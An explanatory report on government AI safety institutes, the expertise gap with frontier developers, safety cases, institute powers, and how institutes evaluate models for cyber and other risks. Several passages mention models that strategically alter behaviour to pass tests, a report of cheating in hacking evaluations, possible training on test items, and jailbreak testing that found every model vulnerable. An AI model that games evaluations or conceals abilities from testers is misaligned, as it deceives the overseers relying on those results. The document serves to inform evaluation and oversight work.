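# Government AI safety institutes and the expertise gap between frontier AI developers and regulators

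## What does a government need to know to judge a frontier AI system?

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in existence. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. As the technology improves, a system at the frontier in 2024 may be unremarkable in 2026. Governments took up the term in November 2023, when countries at a summit at Bletchley Park in England signed a declaration on the risks of such systems, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories were concerned partly that nobody fully understands what these systems can do, which makes them hard to predict (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*).

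A developer here is a company that designs and trains a frontier AI system, not one that only builds products on someone else's model. There are only a handful, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several have a safety framework, a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. A typical framework lists some dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and specifies the extra safeguards the company will need once a model crosses it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) counted sixteen companies that had promised to publish a framework and four that had already done so.

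The companies write these policies and run most of the tests, so a government that wants to know whether a model is safe starts with the developer's account of it.

### Why an institute is usually not a regulator

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set requirements for developers and enforce them. The European Union's AI Office, for example, can demand documents from developers and fine them. An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks, usually without power to block a release. Araujo, Fort and Guest studied the first three institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, and found that none had regulatory powers.

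The oldest institute is the UK's, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is now the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute would not be a regulator, would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not certify any system as safe. Ministers reasoned that governments had to understand the technology better before they could write effective rules for it. They also conceded that the tests were immature and might miss the limits of what a model can do, which left the institute badly placed to license models.

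The drawback of this arrangement is dependence on the companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model and relies on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and British testers did not regain access for 17 days.

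An institute can still matter a good deal. The AI Security Institute describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks, and that understanding sometimes reaches the head of government. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter from the institute before a parliamentary committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned in the letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The institute provided the assessment but left Burnham to decide how to respond.

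The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department whose officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can also voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models, which officials select using a classified test of hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a criticism that applies well beyond this arrangement: the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside experts are in a position to catch errors.

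### Facts, skill and judgement

Suppose a developer reports that its new model broke into only 2 of 40 practice networks in a hacking test, and concludes that the model could not give serious help to a criminal. An official who has to decide whether to believe this may lack several things needed to judge it.

The official may not know which version of the model the company tested, how many attempts it got at each network and with what tools, or whether it has since broken into any real systems. The developer holds nearly all of this information. The problem is worse for models that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation (2026)* notes that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. To establish that it has legal authority over a system, a regulator may also need information that it cannot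 demand until it has that authority.

Even if the developer hands everything over, the official knows only that the model scored 2 out of 40 under those conditions. A model's score depends heavily on how hard the tester tries to get the most out of it, through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. This work is called elicitation, and a team that is good at it might get the same model into 15 networks. In 2023, British ministers listed evaluators underestimating a system among the UK institute's possible research topics. Buhl and colleagues add that future systems may strategically change their behaviour to pass a test. It takes skill to rerun the test and interpret the results well enough to tell whether the model could not break into the other networks or merely did not.

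Suppose, finally, that a skilled government team repeats the test and also gets 2 out of 40. The report could still mislead by omission, even if every sentence in it were true. The 40 networks might all be of a kind that this model handles badly. The company might have tested a version that tends to refuse hacking requests, which a determined user could get around. Or the model might do poorly alone but make a mediocre human hacker much better, and nobody tested that. A newcomer would think the report complete, while someone who has run many such tests would probably notice the missing experiment. The judgement to know which omissions matter is harder to check for than either of the other things, since an official who lacks it may not realise it.

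An information gap exists when the developer has data that the regulator has not seen. Even when both have the same data, there can still be an expertise gap, which is a difference in the skill or judgement needed to interpret it.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof (2026)* draws a similar line for legal disputes. It lists seven advantages that AI companies have over the people who request evidence from them. The list includes access to the model, documentation and usage logs, with separate entries for expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. The paper argues that debate has centred on access to models and data and has neglected those last three.

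It also notes that expertise affects whether a party can formulate a targeted request. An expertise gap can therefore keep an information gap open. An official who has never heard of elicitation will not ask how much of it the developer did, and the answer will stay in the company's files even if the law entitles the official to it.

Governments sometimes have the advantage over companies. Some national security tests require such sensitive knowledge that only governments can run them, as the UK government argued when it founded its AI safety institute. A developer may know its model thoroughly and still not know which details of weapons chemistry would be dangerous to reveal.

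A regulator may also lack knowledge because nobody has it. Buhl and colleagues note that even developers do not understand in detail how their systems work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity (2026)* distinguishes company secrecy, which disclosure can in principle remove, from a widening gap between what systems can do and what their overseers can assess, which disclosure alone does not close. It warns that regulators rely on expertise that lets them talk credibly with developers without building systems themselves, and that this expertise becomes inadequate as systems become more opaque. That seems plausible, but it is partly a different problem. If a system is opaque to its own makers, a regulator who knew everything they know would still not understand it.

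### What a safety case contains

A government could ask a developer only for its test results, or also for the reasoning that leads from those results to the conclusion that the model is safe to release. Buhl and colleagues favour the second approach, in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft, among other things. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Test results alone do not meet this standard, and neither does a list of good practices that the company has followed.

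A safety case has four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model, but they don't suggest that it would be good enough for a real one.

The scope defines which system the case covers and under what conditions. In the sketch, the system is a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), available to anyone with a free online account. The scope also includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, and for some additional training. If the model improves beyond this margin, the developer has to prepare a new case.

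The objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use vaguer objectives, or substitutes such as a limit on certain abilities.

The arguments are claims that connect the evidence to the objectives. The evidence is whatever supports those claims: test results, reports by outsiders who attacked the system, expert opinion, forecasts, and records of company procedures.

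The report of the failed hacking test would go under evidence, and it is a long way from there to one in ten million. Nobody can measure a probability that small by running 40 tests, or 40,000. The developer has to bridge the distance with an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. For hacking it might go like this:

1. To cause a disaster through hacking, the model would need to be able to break into well-defended networks.
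2. A model with that ability would do well on the company's test.
3. This model did badly, by a margin wide enough to cover a year of improvements.
4. So this model cannot cause a disaster through hacking.

The score is relevant only to step 3. Steps 1 and 2 are claims about how attacks happen and what the test measures, and if either is wrong, the score is irrelevant. A regulator that only repeated the test would be checking only step 3, which is the easiest part of the argument to check.

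The developer's safety framework is not enough to judge a system either. The framework may set a threshold for hacking ability below which a model needs no further safeguards, and the model may well be below it. But in a safety case, the developer also has to justify the threshold.

Inability arguments will stop working if models keep improving, because a model will eventually pass the test. Developers must then argue that their safeguards will hold, or that the system can be trusted not to use its abilities for harm. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting such arguments. The UK institute's letter of November 2026 suggests the difficulty remains.

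### The claim about tacit knowledge

Buhl and colleagues say that whether safety cases work better than specific rules, such as a list of tests that every developer must run, depends on the industry. They set out six conditions that favour safety cases: rules are hard to specify, rules are slow to change once made, developers know much more than regulators, the activity is dangerous, there are few developers to cover, and those developers can afford the cost. They estimate how likely each condition is to hold for frontier AI.

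They call the third condition "information asymmetry" and define it as developers having significantly better access to both relevant information and expertise. They rate it "likely" for three reasons. AI expertise is naturally concentrated in the frontier companies, although several governments have founded AI safety institutes to build their own capacity. Developers also have more information about their systems, and have it earlier. Finally, "some tacit knowledge may be difficult to convey even with information sharing requirements". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in practice but have not written down or cannot fully write down.

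Buhl and colleagues claim only that "some" tacit knowledge "may" be difficult to convey, and the claim takes up part of one cell in a table. They base the table on earlier writing about safety cases and regulation in general, and they give no example of such knowledge. They also do not say that the institutes have failed or that disclosure is useless.

According to a footnote elsewhere in the paper, it is hard to imagine that in practice a developer would have good reasons for thinking a system is safe that it could not easily write down. Tacit knowledge may still matter a lot for judging those reasons. An experienced team may be able to write out why it thinks a model is safe, while the skill of finding flaws in that document stays with people who have built and tested models. The regulator would then receive the whole argument and still be poorly equipped to challenge it.

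Buhl and colleagues treat the expertise gap as a reason to put the burden on developers. Because developers know more, it is more efficient for them to work out which safety practices are adequate and to defend their choice. The problem with this proposal is that somebody has to judge the defence, and the same gap makes that harder. Buhl and colleagues recognise this and call a capable review body essential. They also warn decision-makers against relying too much on safety cases until reviewers have built up their capacity, and accept that governments may need to pay unusually high salaries to get the right people.

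They also describe how the gap could reinforce itself. A regulator that must write specific rules has to learn what good practice looks like, but one that waits for developers to propose it can know less and rely more on the industry. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees.

Going back to specific rules would still require expertise, because an agency that does not understand hacking tests will write bad rules about them. The main difference is that the regulator would need the expertise when drafting the rules instead of at each safety case review, when a release date may be approaching and a company may be waiting for the answer.

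How much this matters depends on what the regulator lacks. If it mostly lacks facts, many of them could come from a disclosure rule, meaning a law, code or agreement under which a developer gives information to the government or the public. Training and practice should help if it lacks skill. But if it lacks judgement that experts cannot write down, a longer report will not convey it, and the regulator will need access to the people who have it.

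## Which AI safety institutes exist, and what powers and access do they have?

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first AI safety institute in a speech on 26 October 2023 and launched it a week later at the Bletchley Park summit. The United States announced its own on 1 November, the first day of the summit and two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The American institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards.

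In both countries, officials created the institute without legislation, by setting up a team and asking the companies to cooperate. At Bletchley several developers voluntarily agreed to a government role in pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release. In another voluntary agreement, made under Biden, the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the new American institute and follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

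Setting up the institutes without legislation was fast, but it meant a later government could rename an institute, move it or change its job just as easily. Later governments in both countries have done so.

### The institutes that followed

Japan opened an institute in February 2024, inside a public information technology agency under its economy ministry. In May 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its institute. Canada and South Korea followed in November 2024, Canada in its industry department and South Korea in a large state-funded electronics laboratory. France and India announced theirs in January 2025. Australia announced one in November 2025, with an opening planned for early 2026.

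AI safety institutes are organised in different ways. France's brings together four existing organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency and a public testing laboratory, but is not a separate legal entity. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry jointly direct it. India's is a hub that assigns projects to universities and other partners. The UK's AI Security Institute reports having over 100 technical staff of its own.

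Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in 10 other countries, often set up with British help. They take the figure from a British government announcement of May 2024, when leaders meeting in Seoul agreed to link their institutes. The figure is probably too high for that date, because some signatories, including Germany and Italy, had no institute.

The Seoul agreement led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union. The members exchange research and run some tests together. The network has no treaty basis, and membership gives an institute no right to access a model that another member is testing. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International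 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

China was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, but it has a rough counterpart to them. In February 2025, around the time of an AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese research bodies including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in talks with foreign institutes. The association has no power over companies, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, does. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to assess their safety and register them with the regulator, which can keep unregistered ones off the market. The British and American institutes have no comparable power. But much of the Chinese assessment concerns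 forbidden political content, so a chatbot that passes may still be dangerous in the ways that worried the governments at Bletchley.

South Korea's institute is unusual because it has a basis in statute, the AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026. But even this Act gives the power to investigate companies to the science ministry rather than the institute.

| Body | Place in government | Legal basis | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it stop a release? |
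|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Cabinet Office, under a decision of July 2026 | Government decision | No | No |
| US centre | Commerce Department | Executive action | No | No |
| Japan | Public agency under the economy ministry | Government decision | No | No |
| Singapore | University research centre | Government designation | No | No |
| South Korea | State-funded laboratory | AI Basic Act | No, but the science ministry can investigate | No |
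| Canada | Industry department | Government decision | No | No |
| France | Joint programme of existing public bodies | Government decision | No | No |
| India | Government AI programme with outside partners | Government decision | No | No |
| Australia | Industry department | Government decision | No | No |
| China's association | Group of research bodies | None of its own | No | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | AI Act | Yes, with fines for refusal | No approval before release, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

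### The EU AI Office

The European Union handles both testing and enforcement through one body, the AI Office, which the European Commission set up in early 2024 inside its department for digital policy. The AI Act, adopted later that year, gave the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, a power it exercises through the Office. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the main enforcement powers, including fines, followed on 2 August 2026.

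If an official at the AI Office doubted the developer's report that its model broke into 2 of 40 practice networks, the official could start with Article 91 of the Act, which lets the Commission demand documents and other information. Article 92 would let the Office evaluate the model if the answers were not enough. The Office could ask for access through the interface customers use or by deeper technical means, including the source code, and the Commission could appoint independent experts to do the work. The Office can also open an evaluation to investigate a serious risk across the EU, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

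If the evaluation goes badly, Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access or supplies false information.

Unlike a licensing system, this still lets a developer release a model in Europe without the Office's approval, and the Office can act only after it finds a problem. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

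The powers mostly address the information gap, but the Office also needs people who can run evaluations or at least judge whether outside experts ran them well. A regulator with strong powers but few experienced testers might learn less about a model than the UK institute can when a developer voluntarily gives it access.

### The UK institute loses access

The UK's AI Security Institute has no powers of this kind. Its standing depends on what it describes to recruits as "priority access to top models".

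Ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the UK institute's name in February 2025, and said that it would concentrate on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run the institute from the start. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. The institute's website still placed it in the old department in October 2026, but the website was probably out of date, since the Cabinet Office document records the prime minister's decision.

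The transfer gave the institute no new legal powers, and two months later it had trouble getting access to new models. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report the next day.

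Accounts differ on how much choice the companies had. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes a request, as Stan does. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House ordered the companies to stop. The difference may have mattered little in practice, since Anthropic appears to have complied. The company did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had announced as available only to certain American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

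In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reports that Anthropic twice in a month did not submit a model to the institute. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. British testers can examine a model as ordinary customers once it is on general sale, although by then any dangerous flaw has already reached the public, but they could not do this with Mythos 5.1.

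The American reason was national security. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. That makes sense for a model that is good at hacking, because defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. It is a weaker reason to delay tests of other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, where British testers might find something the Americans had missed.

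The official also said that the US had followed this policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, it is unclear why anyone had to make a special request in September. Perhaps the US had usually gone first without insisting that Britain wait. The US government had also intervened earlier. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration in July as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the government had earlier in the year blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

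The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher, drawing on that report, attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and lists Google DeepMind as a third company whose unreleased models the institute could test again. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the reversal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November, treat the restored access as fact.

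Their 17-day figure matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption may have been longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published its story.

Seventeen days can be the whole period in which a pre-deployment test is useful, because a company with a finished model may have only a few weeks to spare before release. An institute that regains its access after the launch can no longer influence that launch.

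The episode also suggests that a legal right of access might not be enough. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain would need legislation to create such a right and end its reliance on goodwill. A law would help if a company were merely reluctant, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and neither could satisfy both a British legal demand and a contrary request from the White House. A company in that position might delay its release in Britain, which would still leave the institute without the model.

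Burnham has so far relied on persuasion. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles that he wants other countries to adopt during Britain's G20 presidency. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks. He asked developers to be transparent, offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, and offered other countries its expertise. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

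Burnham went slightly further before a parliamentary committee on 30 November, suggesting that the independent experts might work inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, asked whether the companies would accept such principles. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to their leaders and that some people in the industry thought intervention was necessary. If he is right, Britain may get a good deal of access by agreement. The companies could still withdraw that access, and another government can interrupt it, as happened in September.

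### The American centre changes its name and stops publishing

The American institute kept its original name for less than two years. President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 but left the institute in place. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as a move away from regulation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The president prefers the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general, so the new name does not mean the centre now works only on machines that surpass humans.

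The centre's turnover of directors is more worrying than its name changes. ABC News reports that the government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent body has since served as acting director.

In mid-2026 the centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer did not consider it a burden.

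ABC News contrasts the centre with the American road safety agency, whose researchers crash cars with dummies inside, publish the results and set national standards. The centre has never had the power to set binding standards, but for a time it published results, which let outsiders judge its methods and compare its findings with the companies' claims about their own models.

### Executive Order 14409

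Trump's administration also came to want early access to models, mainly because the models could be used in cyberattacks. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

The order works in two stages, the first of which determines which models it covers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's hacking abilities. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

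The second stage is a voluntary framework for those models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by another law firm, lists three things that a developer may do under it:

1. Consult the government on whether a model in development counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
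3. Work with the government to choose partners who will get early access.

The government comes first in this sequence, then selected partners, then the public. The White House asked for much the same order in September, when it wanted US agencies to see new models before the UK institute did.

Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline allowed 90 days for review, and that the White House postponed the signing after companies worried about overregulation. Thirty days may be enough to run existing tests on a new model, but it leaves much less time to follow up a surprising result or build a test for an unexpected ability.

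The order also rules out a compulsory scheme. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, from the law firm Taft, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the approach expands voluntary national security oversight, and that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump rescinded.

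Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, a model that is poor at hacking could give dangerous help with biology and not count as a covered frontier model. Officials could still ask to see it, but this framework would give them no particular reason to.

Keeping the threshold secret is plausibly justified, because a published hacking test could show attackers which abilities to look for and let developers train their models to stay just below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible, which adds to the Federation of American Scientists' worry that no outside expert can catch errors.

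The framework itself is also secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August 2026 that the document was ready and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. The official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. The government had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

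In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would bear directly on the dispute with Britain. He calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, meaning it works like licensing even though the law does not require a licence.

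That description goes further than the public evidence supports. The order lets developers decline, and no published rule penalizes them for doing so. But according to the reports from July and September, the White House was already influencing who received new models, and a company may think it unwise to refuse a government that can create problems for it in other ways. Publishing the framework would resolve some of this uncertainty, but outsiders won't know how voluntary participation is until a developer declines.

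### Who the American testers answer to

The US centre takes part in this testing, but the White House has been taking closer control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help run the centre.

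Cairncross heads the office that reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models from British testers. If the reports are right, Cairncross has helped both to run the American testers and to decide when the British ones could begin.

The informal reporting line to a White House office became public in November, when two former government officials described it to the Associated Press. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre. The October and November stories differ on the details, and neither is based on a published order, but they agree on the direction of the change. Their sources include a White House official, a Commerce Department official and former government staff.

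The White House official quoted in October gave coordination as the reason for the move, saying that working with the Commerce Department had been difficult and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. This concern is reasonable because several agencies have a role under the executive order, a covered model may be available to them for only 30 days, and a warning that takes three weeks to reach the right person would be of little use. According to ABC News, some people also think the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

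Critics fear that political appointees could alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. They have not produced an example, but the centre no longer publishes its reports, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it happened.

Britain also moved its institute closer to the head of government in 2026, and the same worry could apply there. But Burnham published the institute's letter of warning the day after he received it. No law required him to release it, so a prime minister who wanted a more reassuring message could have kept it private.

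The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the American centre and instead pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers.

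## How does an institute test a frontier model, and what has testing shown?

By early 2024 the UK institute (AISI) had tested a frontier model before its release, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. The US centre (CAISI) has done similar work, sometimes jointly with AISI.

Suppose the developer whose model broke into 2 of 40 practice networks invites the UK institute to check the result before release.

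### From the first agreement to the published report

The institute and the developer first agree what the institute will get and when. The institute depends on the developer for nearly everything it needs for the test, including the model, a start date that leaves enough time before launch, and permission to send huge numbers of requests. They must also agree on which version to test. The developer may still be adjusting the model, so testers sometimes examine a snapshot, as AISI did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. If the developer then changes the model, the results may no longer apply.

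The institute can mostly choose for itself which risks to examine. Its first published exercise, in April 2024, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models' ability to act autonomously. A developer can still save the testers time by telling them what has surprised its staff about the model.

Testers can also build the tasks alone. To test hacking, AISI uses both narrow tasks, set at four levels of difficulty, and larger simulations. Many of the narrow tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". The larger simulations, called cyber ranges, are practice networks where the model must chain many steps together, as a real intruder would.

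Institutes have good reason to keep some tasks secret, because if a public test was in a model's training data, the model's score partly reflects memorization. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, looked competitive with leading American models in its developer's own report but did worse on some tests missing from that report, including one that CAISI had kept private. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The developer may have chosen flattering tests, or the model may have been trained on the tests in the report. Outsiders cannot easily tell which without seeing the training data.

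The next step is elicitation. A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. They also write its instructions and limit the number of tokens, or word fragments, it can read and write. Small choices in this setup can affect the results. When CAISI tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on mathematics, the model's scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt from the developer that specified the answer format.

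The computing budget can matter more. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's advice that estimates of cyber risk should be interpreted in light of the computing budget used. A test with too little computing can produce the same falsely reassuring score as one run by an unskilled tester. Testers can experiment with prompts and budgets on their own, but the developer's staff have usually worked with the model for months and may know how to get its best performance.

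AISI wrote a software library called Inspect to run and score the tasks, and released it publicly in 2024. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them, and a way of scoring the results. Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to score because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. For written answers, testers often use a second model to grade, and then have to check its grading.

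Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Sharing the software makes it easier for one team to rerun another's test and means a new institute doesn't have to write its own, but someone still has to decide which tests are worth running.

The testers then read the transcripts, which record what the model did at each step. A score can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model might find the flag in a misplaced file, or fail because a tool was broken. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A single test can produce far more text than a team can read, so the institute has built tools, including Inspect Scout and Transect, to help staff find the passages that need attention. Testers can record a model's commands themselves, but they may need the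 developer's help to see its full reasoning, since companies often show customers only a summary.

The institute then tells the developer what it found, and only the developer can change the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests. In September 2025 OpenAI said that testers at the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and that it had fixed them within one business day. A dangerous ability is usually harder to remove than flaws like these, because the knowledge behind it may also be useful for harmless work.

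Finally, the institute decides what to publish. Some details would help attackers, and an institute that relies on companies' goodwill has a reason not to embarrass them. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes one set of results that covered 22 models without naming them. Testers made 1.8 million attempts to break the models' safeguards or get them to perform illicit tasks, and every model proved vulnerable.

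### Levels of access

How much a tester can conclude depends on how much of the system the developer opens up.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester may be able to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Send requests as a customer would | What an ordinary user can get from the model, and how well its safeguards hold |
| Safeguards removed | Run dangerous tasks without filters blocking them | Whether the model has abilities that the safeguards hide |
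| Visible reasoning | Read the text in which the model works through a task | Why it succeeded or failed, and whether it suspected a test |
| Internal model data | Inspect the numbers inside the model, or train it further | Whether more training brings out an ability that prompts did not |
| Training details | Study the data and methods behind the model | Whether it practised on the test, and what behaviour the developer rewarded |

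Testing a model with "safeguards removed" can mean removing the filters that a developer runs alongside the model to block dangerous requests, removing the model's trained tendency to refuse them, or both. When CAISI measured the abilities of several American models in 2026, it used versions without the filters but with the trained refusals in place, so a low score could partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

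Testers need no permission to look inside an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers set during training. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effect might not survive further training by someone else. Testers could not have found this out if they had only been able to send the models requests. But the weights don't reveal what was in the training data, and many developers of open-weight models keep that private.

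Deeper access also creates more opportunities for theft or leaks. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, draws on 39 experts, some of them from frontier companies, to set out the risks of each type of access. A developer that refuses to share its weights may have something to hide, or it may reasonably doubt that the tester can protect them.

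### The British test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company considered it too dangerous for public release because it could find serious software flaws. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, so an independent test was particularly useful.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. That rate is an average over five runs, each with up to 50 million tokens.

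AISI then gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company's network, called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of the 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so AISI expected it would have done better with more tokens.

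The model could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI warned that this does not show the model is bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the office-computer part of the network before reaching the industrial part.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network, because nobody is defending them and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences.

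Later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3. An official relying on the first report would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name. In the same round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview.

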